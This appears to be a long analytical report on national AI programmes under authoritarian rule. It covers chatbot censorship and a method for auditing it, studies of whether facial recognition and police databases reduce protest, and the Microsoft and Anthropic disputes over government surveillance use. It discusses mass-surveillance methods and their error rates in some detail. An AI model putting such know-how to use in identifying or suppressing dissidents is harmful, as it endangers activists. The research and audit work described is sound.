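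A government can make people discuss the ruling party with the national chatbot, for example in school lessons or in training courses that civil servants can hardly refuse. In a loosely similar side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an AI assistant. When the assistant presented social media favourably, participants' views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This suggests that compulsory use is more worrying than a slanted assistant that people use only for unrelated tasks such as finding recipes, although the participants were American volunteers. Pupils who know that a chatbot promotes the government's views might also discount its answers.

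The evidence on that last point is thin. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were told that a new model was either American or Chinese before debating with it, and the label made no difference to persuasion. But the experiment did not test a model attributed to the participants' own government. The closest to a direct test is a 2024 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, described in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*. It found that government chatbots in China made people more willing to deal with the state online, but it measured engagement rather than political belief.

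### Why isolation matters

A model's censorship restricts people much less when they can use another model. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of Pan and Xu's questions. If three-quarters of the people it refused got answers from a foreign model, only 9% of the questions would go unanswered, compared with the full 36% if the state blocked every alternative. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, before most of its own chatbots were ready.

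Having other sources to choose from protects people less well against omissions than against refusals, because someone who reads a smooth answer that leaves out the Great Firewall has no reason to look elsewhere.

Iran has gone furthest in cutting off the alternatives to a national model. Its vice president for science presented the national AI platform as part of a "war of chips and algorithms". During the 88-day shutdown that Vesteinsson describes, most Iranians could not have reached a foreign chatbot, but the platform was meant to keep working. There appears to be no public evidence that many people used it in those months or that it censored its answers, so Iran's case does not yet show what a national model does when people have no alternative.

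Russia uses a milder version. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* that Russia keeps a list of approved sites online during shutdowns, which pushes people towards domestic services. A national chatbot on such a list would have no foreign competition during a shutdown.

Governments will find it hard to control open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because these can run on a laptop with no internet connection. An offline copy won't include news of recent arrests, but it also won't receive new instructions. China Media Project points out that developers of Chinese models can update and steer the version on their own website or app, but not a copy on someone else's machine.

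### An audit an assessor can run

An assessor doesn't need the developer's help to test a model that is open to the public. The following version borrows from Pan and Xu and from Waight and colleagues:

1. Write 100 questions on subjects that the government censors or punishes, such as protests, prisoners and the ruler's family. Add 30 harmless questions about the same country and 30 about politics abroad.
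2. List the three or four facts that a fair answer to each question must include, before looking at any answers.
3. Translate everything into the national language and one foreign language, and have a second translator check it.
4. Put each question to the national model's public app, to a downloaded copy if there is one, and to two foreign models. Start a new conversation each time and ask five times, since answers vary.
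5. Score refusal as the share of questions a model won't answer, and omission as the share of listed facts missing from the answers it gives.
6. For slant, show raters two unlabelled answers in the same language and ask which is kinder to the government. A result near 50% means no difference.

Some models refuse many questions of every kind, so the refusal score should be a model's refusal rate on sensitive questions minus its rate on harmless ones. Suppose the national model refuses 40% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 30 points, while the foreign models refuse 15% and 5%, a gap of 10. The developer then has to explain the remaining 20 points. With 100 questions, a refusal rate near 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so small differences are weak evidence.

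Measuring slant requires comparing one model's answers across languages and different models' answers in the same language. Comparing languages within one model isn't enough because, as DeepSeek V4 Pro shows, a model that favours the government in every language can have almost no gap between them.

| Result | Likely cause | What to ask the developer for |
|---|---|---|
| The app refuses or deletes an answer that the downloaded copy gives | A filter | The blocked terms, and who can add to them |
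| Both versions refuse, but foreign models answer | Fine-tuning | The sample answers and the instructions to staff |
| All models are kinder to the government in the national language | Training text | The list of sources and what the developer removed |
| Only the national model leaves out the same facts every time | Fine-tuning or selected text | Both of the above, and any official guidance |

The testers should work from outside the country, or at least avoid accounts in residents' names, because the operator may log every question. They should also repeat the audit after a protest or during an election, when the operator has the most reason to change the filter.

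## Weighing the evidence that surveillance technology reduces dissent

A government with linked databases, plenty of chips and a censored chatbot can still face mass protests. It is hard to measure whether surveillance technology makes protests rarer, because governments tend to buy it where they already expect unrest. The best studies partly overcome this problem and suggest that in autocracies the technology somewhat reduces protest and increases arrests. None of them measures the effect of a national data centre or a language model.

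### Facial recognition and unrest in China

For the most ambitious of these studies, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined two large sets of records. From a database of news reports they took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. From the finance ministry they took nearly three million government purchasing contracts, signed between 2013 and 2019. They matched the contracts with a list of 7,837 facial recognition companies to see how much of this AI the security agencies in each prefecture had bought. (A prefecture is a unit of local government between a province and a county.)

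When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A simple comparison between prefectures would therefore be misleading, because the places with the most AI would often be those with the most unrest, and the AI might even appear to cause protests.

The researchers needed something that raises or lowers unrest by chance, and they chose the weather. Storms can keep people at home, and extreme weather can cause hardship that leads them to protest. Weather alone predicted local unrest poorly, so the researchers combined it with whether people were protesting in at least one other prefecture that day, a sign that the country was already tense. On days with protests elsewhere, local weather helped predict whether unrest would break out. The researchers used a statistical procedure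 to choose the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations, which left them less room to pick measures that gave a convenient result.

They then tested whether weather that favours unrest produced less of it where the security agencies already had more facial recognition. In simplified form, the equation is:

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather)

AI is the amount of AI that the agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and weather is the amount of unrest predicted from weather conditions. All variables are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and the full equation also allows for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes over time. The estimates were about −0.01 for a, 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c. In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest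 by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the same change in weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less.

The reduction was more than half where agencies had bought high-resolution cameras along with the AI. Cameras alone had no clear effect. In quarters with average weather, extra AI made almost no difference (the value of *a* is tiny). The technology seems to have mattered mainly when conditions made unrest more likely.

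Two checks make this result more believable. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have the same effect, so the result isn't simply due to modern, well-run prefectures being calmer. A prefecture's recent history of unrest didn't explain it either.

Although the weather varied by chance, the amount of AI did not. A local leader who bought facial recognition may also have recruited informants or settled complaints faster, which could also have reduced unrest. The estimate of c is also rather uncertain. In the version above, it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though it is once the researchers account for population. The unrest figures also come from news reports, so heavier censorship could make unrest appear lower than it was. Censorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect, however, because the results were similar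 for protests, demands and threats, which are probably censored to different degrees.

The purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won their first security contract after a period of unrest had released about 10 more software products two years later, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers. Police contracts could therefore help a government build a domestic AI industry.

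Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, at least so far, or that its AI innovation comes mainly from repression.

### Arrests and public goods under the Golden Shield

China's police ministry proposed an earlier system, the Golden Shield, in 1998. Its first phase, completed by 2005, included population databases, internet monitoring tools and identity card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras.

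Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that autocrats can't tell committed opponents from people who are mildly annoyed, because people hide their opinions from a government that might punish them. The safest course is then to keep most people fairly content with hospitals, welfare and farm support, so that few will follow the committed opponents. Once surveillance identifies those opponents, arresting them costs less than keeping most people content. Xu therefore expected surveillance to bring more arrests and fewer public goods.

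The ministry introduced the system at different times in different places, so Xu could take the change in counties that had it and subtract the change over the same years in counties that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the system. Their trends were similar before it was introduced.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the system |
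|---|---|
| Spending on local police, prosecutors and courts | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
| Recorded political prisoners per county per year | 0.08 to 0.10 more, against an average of 0.13 |
| Welfare spending per county | about 31 million yuan lower |
| Agricultural spending per county | about 10 million yuan lower |
| Hospital beds | 2.4% fewer |
| Grain production | 4.7% lower |

The spending figures are for the first phase, and the other figures are for the street cameras. The ranges come from two statistical methods, whose estimates Xu treats as rough lower and upper limits. "Lower" and "fewer" mean slower growth than in other counties, not an actual fall. Xu found no clear effect on education spending or the number of pupils.

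An extra 0.1 prisoners per county nearly doubles the recorded rate and amounts to roughly 60 more recorded arrests a year across the 660 counties in the camera programme. The true number is probably higher, because the figures come from lists compiled by human rights groups, and many cases never reach those groups.

The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on public goods. Xu points out that city cameras could hardly have made farm services more efficient, so efficiency can't explain the lower farm output. But the counties that received cameras may also have been urbanising faster and losing farmland. Xu adjusts for land area, population and industry, though these adjustments may not fully account for that difference. Urbanisation is a less likely explanation for the drop in welfare spending.

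Xu also did not measure protest. More arrests show that the police acted on what they learned, but not that dissent declined. By 2017, the average number of prisoners was about the same in counties with and without the cameras. The police may have already arrested most of the activists, or the remaining ones may have learned to hide. Xu's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Protest and survival across autocracies

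*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) provides evidence from more than one country. It builds an index from six expert ratings by V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world. The ratings cover how far a government censors, monitors and shuts down social media, how far it filters and shuts down the internet, and whether it offers state-controlled alternatives to social media.

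In a study of autocracies from 2001 to 2017, when a regime's digital repression score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of any anti-government protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so this is a modest effect. Regimes that increased digital repression also went on to torture and kill more opponents, which suggests that digital tools support violent repression rather than replace it.

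The link between digital repression and regime survival is weaker. Regimes with more digital repression had an annual risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 3.7%. But when a regime increased its digital repression, its risk of collapse barely changed. The first result may simply mean that durable regimes are also good at digital repression. The data include only 41 collapses, so a small real effect would be hard to detect.

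Cambodia shows how hard it is to isolate the cause of a decline in protests. After a disputed election in 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook and later set up a unit to monitor the internet. Anti-government protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one in 2017. The government had also used brute force against the protesters, which could explain much of the decline.

### Why technology may help both sides but increase repression

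Phones and social media help protesters organise as well as helping police watch them. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a game-theoretic model of this. A government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventing an opposition from organising. At the same time, the opposition chooses how much effort, p, to put into mobilising people. The government falls only if prevention fails and mobilisation succeeds:

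chance that the government falls = [1 − S(r)] × G(p)

S(r) is the chance that prevention works, and G(p) is the chance that an opposition that does organise brings down the government. Better technology, t, makes effort easier for both sides.

In this model, the government puts more effort into prevention when it expects more mobilisation, because prevention is then more valuable. If the opposition expects more prevention, it does less, because its effort is more likely to be wasted. Better technology therefore always leads to more preventive repression, even if it helps only the opposition, because the government prepares for the larger threat.

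In a simple example of what can happen to the government, S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and each side's cost is its effort squared, divided by 2t. The government then does best with r = t × p, and the opposition with p = t × (1 − r). Together, these give r = t² ÷ (1 + t²) and p = t ÷ (1 + t²).

| Level of technology, t | Chance that prevention works | Chance that an organised opposition wins | Chance that the government falls |
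|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

In this example, technology first endangers the government and then protects it. The values of t are invented, so they don't show which row a real country is in. But the pattern may help explain why social media looked dangerous to autocrats around 2011 and much less so later.

The model also implies that someone who studies only past uprisings will underestimate how much surveillance reduces dissent, because the movements that a government stopped early never became uprisings.

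The model's main weakness is the assumption that more repressive effort always makes prevention more likely to work. In the model, police never arrest the wrong person, and arrests never create new opponents.

### The problem of false alarms

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept that AI can help a government identify known people and filter predictable content. They doubt that it can find future troublemakers by searching a whole population, because real threats are so rare that most alarms will be false.

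The reasoning depends on the base rate, the share of people who really are what the system is looking for. If b is the base rate, d the share of real threats that the system flags and f the share of innocent people it flags by mistake, then:

share of alarms that are right = (d × b) ÷ [d × b + f × (1 − b)]

Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. On average, it flags 9.9 of the ten. It also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so only about 0.1% of the people it flags are real threats.

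The agency could make the system stricter. If it then flagged only 0.01% of innocent people but caught only six of the ten threats, there would be about 100 false alarms, and 6% of all alarms would be right. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice between false alarms and missed threats the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A better model reduces both kinds of error, but someone still has to decide how much of each to accept.

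They give two further reasons why better technology won't solve the problem. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, for example by using code words or leaving their phones at home. Officials also distort the data. They may hide unrest to avoid blame or exaggerate threats to look vigilant. The authors expect governments to swing between tight control and sudden loosening as the damage from each mistake becomes obvious.

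### Health codes, blank paper and Iran's cameras

Their main example is China's health code system. During the pandemic, an app gave each person a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. Some people received red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, local officials reportedly turned codes red for customers of rural banks in Henan province who wanted to travel to a protest about their savings.

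The wrongly assigned codes fit the argument about false alarms, but the Henan case doesn't. Officials there already knew which people they wanted to stop and had a system that could stop them, so they weren't trying to predict who might cause trouble. The case made many people distrust the codes, but it also clearly shows how infrastructure built for one purpose can give officials a new means of coercion.

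In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped many of the restrictions on 7 December, but it also detained or pressured some protesters. These White Paper protests are good evidence that extensive surveillance can't reliably prevent protest when millions of people share a grievance. They are weaker evidence that false alarms were to blame, since the lockdowns themselves made people angry and economic strain gave the government another reason to change course.

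Iran's government responded to the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022 by installing AI street cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory hijab rules, but many women continued to break them. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since 1979. They write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

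The cameras clearly failed to secure obedience, more likely because too many women were willing to take the risk than because the technology was inaccurate. The cameras were used to detect a visible offence, which is much easier than predicting dissent. Iran's reliance on gunfire also fits Frantz and colleagues' finding that digital repression and violence tend to go together.

All these examples are cases in which people did protest, which is a weakness in light of Dragu and Lupu's model. Nobody knows how many protests the health codes or the cameras prevented. The weather study is better evidence on that point because it includes quarters in which conditions favoured unrest but little happened.

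### When false alarms matter less

An agency with several sources of data can reduce false alarms. Suppose it runs a second check, also 99% accurate, on everyone the first check flagged. If the mistakes are independent, only 1% of the 10,000 innocent people flagged the first time are flagged again. The share of correct alarms rises to about 9%, and a third such check raises it to about 91%.

Record linkage makes such checks possible, but their mistakes are rarely independent. In the earlier example of the meeting in the hall, Ana's phone and travel card would both place her near the building even if she was visiting her mother, so the second record would repeat the first one's mistake. The last two rows below assume that each further check wrongly flags 30% of the innocent people flagged by the one before.

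| Checks on a million people | Real threats flagged, out of ten | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two, independent | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three, independent | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |
| Two, overlapping mistakes | 9.8 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Three, overlapping mistakes | 9.7 | 900 | 1.1% |

Combining data therefore weakens the objection only to the extent that one source can correct errors in another. A phone record and a tram record from the same afternoon add little to each other. Messages about the meeting would add more, because an innocent visitor is unlikely to have written any. An agency could also use a language model for the extra check, which would cost little at the prices Lermen and colleagues paid. But the model would repeat the original mistake if it relied on the same records.

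The base rate also depends on whom the government considers a threat. It might be ten in a million for organisers of an uprising. If the government wants to find everyone who might join a protest, the rate could be 1%, and the same 99% accurate system would then be right about roughly half the people it flags. But no one has shown that a system can predict dissent with 99% accuracy, and predicting human behaviour is much harder than matching faces.

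The rarity of dissent matters much less when the police want to identify someone than when they want to predict dissent. They may already have a photograph of a protester or an anonymous post they dislike, so they are looking for one person who certainly exists. For example, Moscow's metro cameras identified Nikolay Glukhin after he had demonstrated alone in 2019. Language models probably help the police more with identification than with prediction, since the models can already identify many anonymous writers.

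A government may also not mind false alarms, as the mass detentions in Xinjiang suggest. A high error rate limits repression only if mistakes cause problems for the government, such as wasted police time, public anger or defeat in court.

### Fear and backlash

Surveillance can discourage dissent even if it is inaccurate, because people who think they may be watched tend to be careful. In a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, a reminder about government surveillance reduced answers to sensitive questions by about three percentage points. An assurance of privacy made no difference. The effect is small, but it came from a single reminder, and people who live under surveillance get reminders all the time.

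Anastasopoulos and Lian call this use of fear a bluff. They expect it to fail once people see the system make obvious mistakes, since someone who may be punished even after obeying has less reason to obey. This is plausible, given research cited by Xu in which targeted repression deterred protest better than random repression did. But people would have to learn about the mistakes, and a government that controls the media can hide many of them.

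Survey experiments suggest that learning how surveillance works makes people like it less. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) surveyed 2,133 Chinese internet users, most of them young, a few months after the White Paper protests. Everyone read about the benefits of digital surveillance, and some also read that the state used it to monitor citizens, suppress dissent or both, with the blocked bank customers as one example. They then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

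| Kind of surveillance | Average rating | Change after reading about both monitoring and repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | −0.14 |
| Tracking phone locations | about 2.7 | −0.27 |
| Analysing phone use | about 2.2 | −0.22 |

The type of surveillance affected public support more than information about repression did. Public cameras remained popular even among people who had just read about their misuse, whereas most kinds of phone monitoring were much less popular to begin with. A system that analyses everyone's messages might therefore provoke more opposition than one that monitors the streets, if people know about it.

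In *Knowing is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka ran a similar experiment with 4,507 people in China. Information about the repressive side of digital control made them feel less happy and secure, and slightly increased negative feelings such as anger and fear. It worsened their opinion of a fictional case more than their opinion of the government's real policies. Some participants may have been afraid to criticise the government in a survey, while others may have persuaded themselves to accept what they couldn't avoid.

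Support for digital government can also be high at first. In *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) found that 70.1% of the comparison group in Russia approved of a system that would make the bureaucracy more efficient but also have some powers to punish. Support fell in Russia, Germany, Turkey and the United States when people learned how a government might misuse such tools.

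None of these experiments shows that people act on their dislike. Opposing phone monitoring in an anonymous survey is far easier than joining a protest, and monitoring makes protest more dangerous. People can resent surveillance more while protesting less, which would fit both the surveys and the findings of Beraja and colleagues.

Whether resentment eventually endangers the government depends partly on whether surveillance can still detect it. Xu expects digital surveillance to reveal people's real opinions, while Anastasopoulos and Lian expect it to make people hide them. Both can be true for different kinds of data, because it is easier to stop criticising the government online than to avoid travelling, paying for things or carrying a phone. Xu also accepts that repression may make people hide more in the long run.

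### How far this applies to national AI programmes

The studies measured surveillance technology in autocracies. None compared a country that built its own data centres or language models with one that relied on foreign services.

| Study | What it covered | What it did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues | Facial recognition that Chinese security agencies bought from companies, 2013–2019 | State-owned computing power and models that analyse text |
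| Xu | Chinese police databases, identity scanners and street cameras, up to 2017 | Most recent AI, and any direct count of protests |
| Frantz and colleagues | Censorship, monitoring and shutdowns in autocracies, 2001–2017 | The separate effect of AI |
| Chen and Zhan | Opinions about cameras and phone monitoring in China, 2023 | What people did afterwards |

The Golden Shield is the closest match to a national programme. The central government paid for most of it, and it connected local police to population databases across the country. But it was a police system from the beginning. A national cluster for universities and companies would have similar effects only if the police could use it and had data to run on it. Private companies supplied the facial recognition technology, so the findings on it don't depend on who owns the computers.

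There is even less evidence about democracies. A government that expects to lose an election or a court case over wrongful arrests has more reason to worry about false alarms than the Chinese government does. Its police could still use the same tools against individual activists, so the lack of studies does not show that activists in democracies are safe.

An assessor can at least find out how a particular surveillance system performs. The agency should be able to say how many alarms the system raised in the past year, how many led to a search or an arrest, and how many were correct. The total matters because 200 correct alarms out of 400 is a much better record than 200 out of 40,000. The agency should also say what happened to the people it flagged by mistake and how many threats it later learned it had missed. If the system combines several databases, the assessor should check a sample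 of false alarms to see whether the same innocent fact, such as living near the scene of a protest, triggered a flag in more than one database.

A government that is still introducing a system could make a much better test possible by drawing lots to decide which districts get it first. Independent researchers could then compare protests, arrests and complaints in the early and late districts. The comparison would need to run for several years, since the gap in arrests that Xu found lasted at least four years before it closed.

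## Finding out whether suppliers can refuse a government

A technology company can stop a government from misusing its products only if it learns about the misuse and still has something to withhold. Two recent cases show how much a company can do. In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. In early 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans, and the US government tried to cut it off from federal work.

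### How dependence can restrain a state

Many companies' terms of use forbid mass surveillance, and a cloud company can disable a customer's account. It can see how much storage and processing the customer pays for, even if it never opens the files. Its engineers may work out what the service is for, and they can object, resign or talk to reporters. The company also answers to courts, shareholders and newspapers in its home country, none of which a foreign customer controls.

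How much of this survives depends on what the government gets from the company.

| Restraint | Government rents a service on the company's cloud | Company's model runs on systems the government controls | Government owns the servers and holds the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Apply, and the company can enforce them | Apply, but the company relies on the government's word | The agency writes its own rules |
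| Knowledge of the use | Bills, storage volumes, support requests | Whatever the customer reveals | None outside the state |
| Staff who object | The company's engineers | The model's developers, who may know little about the use | Officials and contractors, often under secrecy laws |
| Courts and press abroad | Those of the company's home country | The same | Usually none |
| Power to switch off | Immediate | Only by withholding new versions | None, apart from refusing new chips and repairs |

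A state in the last column still faces its own courts and press, if they are free to act.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

The Associated Press (AP) found that the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to compile, transcribe and translate intercepted calls and texts, according to a later AP story in the Manila Bulletin (2025). In May 2025 Microsoft acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the military during the Gaza war, but said an internal review had found "no evidence" that anyone had used Azure to target or harm people.

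On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine, reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure. Firstpost puts the reported scale at "a million calls an hour" and up to 8,000 terabytes of data. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said its standard terms prohibited this type of use. eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* reports that employees and activists were also protesting.

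Microsoft cut the unit off on 25 September, 50 days after The Guardian's report, by disabling specified subscriptions, including some storage and AI tools. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The company's president explained the decision in a memo to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). The reviewers had read Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and emails, but not the customer's files. They found evidence for parts of The Guardian's report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

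Smith also admitted that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. A hospital would want those commitments from its cloud provider, but they also mean that a company can host an archive of intercepted calls without knowing what is in it until a newspaper reports it.

The Guardian's account, quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, says the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to a request for comment. Lawfare reports that military officials told Israeli media the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, and that the cut-off did no damage. The officials had an obvious reason to play down any damage. The unit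 lost tools it had been paying for, but probably no recordings.

This case involved surveillance of people under occupation, which limits what we can learn from it about a state watching its own citizens. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote out the Israeli government, so pressure on its suppliers is one of the few ways they can restrain it. Citizens of a democracy have other ways, but people under an authoritarian government may depend on outsiders nearly as much as Palestinians do.

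If the customer were an interior ministry recording its own residents, the company would see much the same storage bills and depend on much the same kind of leak, but there might be less publicity. The Gaza war had the world's attention, while a call archive in a small country may never attract a team of investigative reporters. An interior ministry can also show the company a domestic law that permits the surveillance, and it may be able to arrest the company's local staff. The case is good evidence that a supplier can act against a government customer, but much weaker evidence that one would do so over ordinary domestic policing.

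### Anthropic and the US defence department

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change the model or shut it down once it was running on the department's systems.

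In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers, and a model could use them to piece together the lives of millions of people. According to Tech Policy Press, these stockpiles of data were central to the dispute. The department's spokesman said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Both sides may have been sincere, because analysing purchased data may be legal even though it is surveillance in the ordinary sense of the word.

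#### The government's response

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that might endanger government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the second treats the company as essential to national security.

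Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. In early March the department made the designation formal under two separate laws and told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

#### Two courts, two answers

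Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March, and the courts disagreed.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The department had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that the company might tamper with a future version. A day after the formal designation, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed the company to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic.

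The Washington case concerned a broader law, passed in 2018. On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the department acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

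Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. That seems right. If the ruling stands, an American company that limits how the military may use its product could risk much more than losing the contract.

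Going into December 2026, one designation was void and the other was in force. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the appeals court's decision lets the department continue removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal the California decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

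The government has not behaved consistently either. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration did not entirely agree about the company. Lin's order cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

#### What rival suppliers agreed to

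OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It permits use for "all lawful purposes", but the models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates a safety system that includes programs to check for forbidden uses. On 2 March the company added a clause that its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The clause also covers purchased personal data, according to the text in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains that the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use the models.

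The original contract refers to existing laws and policies, but one critic told Fortune (2026) that nothing OpenAI had published would stop the department from changing those policies. Tech Policy Press asked what "intentionally" means for Americans whose records appear in a large dataset that an agency collected for another reason.

Google followed in April with a classified deal for "any lawful government purpose", and Elon Musk's xAI already had a classified agreement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The Next Web reports that Google's limits on mass surveillance are advisory and that the government can ask for changes to the safety settings. More than 580 employees had signed a letter against the deal. Fortune (2026) reports that a staff revolt in 2018 led Google to give up Project Maven, which used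 AI to analyse drone footage for the military, but that management did not give way this time.

OpenAI's clause is looser than Anthropic's was, but it may be easier to enforce because OpenAI runs the system and can look for violations, whereas Anthropic had no way to check for them. An assessor who compared only the wording would probably rank the two in the wrong order.

The department still had AI after Anthropic's refusal. In March an official said that it would take more than a month to start moving off Claude, which the military was using in operations in Iran, and that work on alternatives had begun, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The dispute revealed contract terms that the public would normally never see, and it probably helped produce OpenAI's extra clause. There is no public evidence that the department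 had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, so the case shows how a government may react to a limit but not whether the limit had prevented anything.

#### Whether a company should have this power

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) backed the government in court. It argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a company with such a veto could also use it for bad reasons, such as pressure from a foreign customer.

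The argument is strongest when the law is up to date and courts enforce it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology (ACLU and CDT, 2026) pointed to the wide range of data that the department and other agencies already collect, and to the dangers of applying AI to it. If legislators have never considered that combination, "lawful" may just mean that nobody has banned it yet. A supplier's refusal to sell is also a limited veto while the government can buy from someone else, as it did here.

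Microsoft refused a foreign government, while Anthropic refused its own, which could and did threaten Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic was still able to take the government to court and win some of the time. A company that runs a national AI programme is likely to be in an even weaker position, because the state may be its main customer, its regulator and sometimes its owner.

### Suppliers that helped

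Suppliers have often helped governments watch their residents, even when they were free to refuse. In September 2025 AP published an investigation based on tens of thousands of leaked emails, as well as corporate and government documents. According to Voice for Tibet's summary, *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, American companies sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance firms, despite repeated warnings from Congress and the press.

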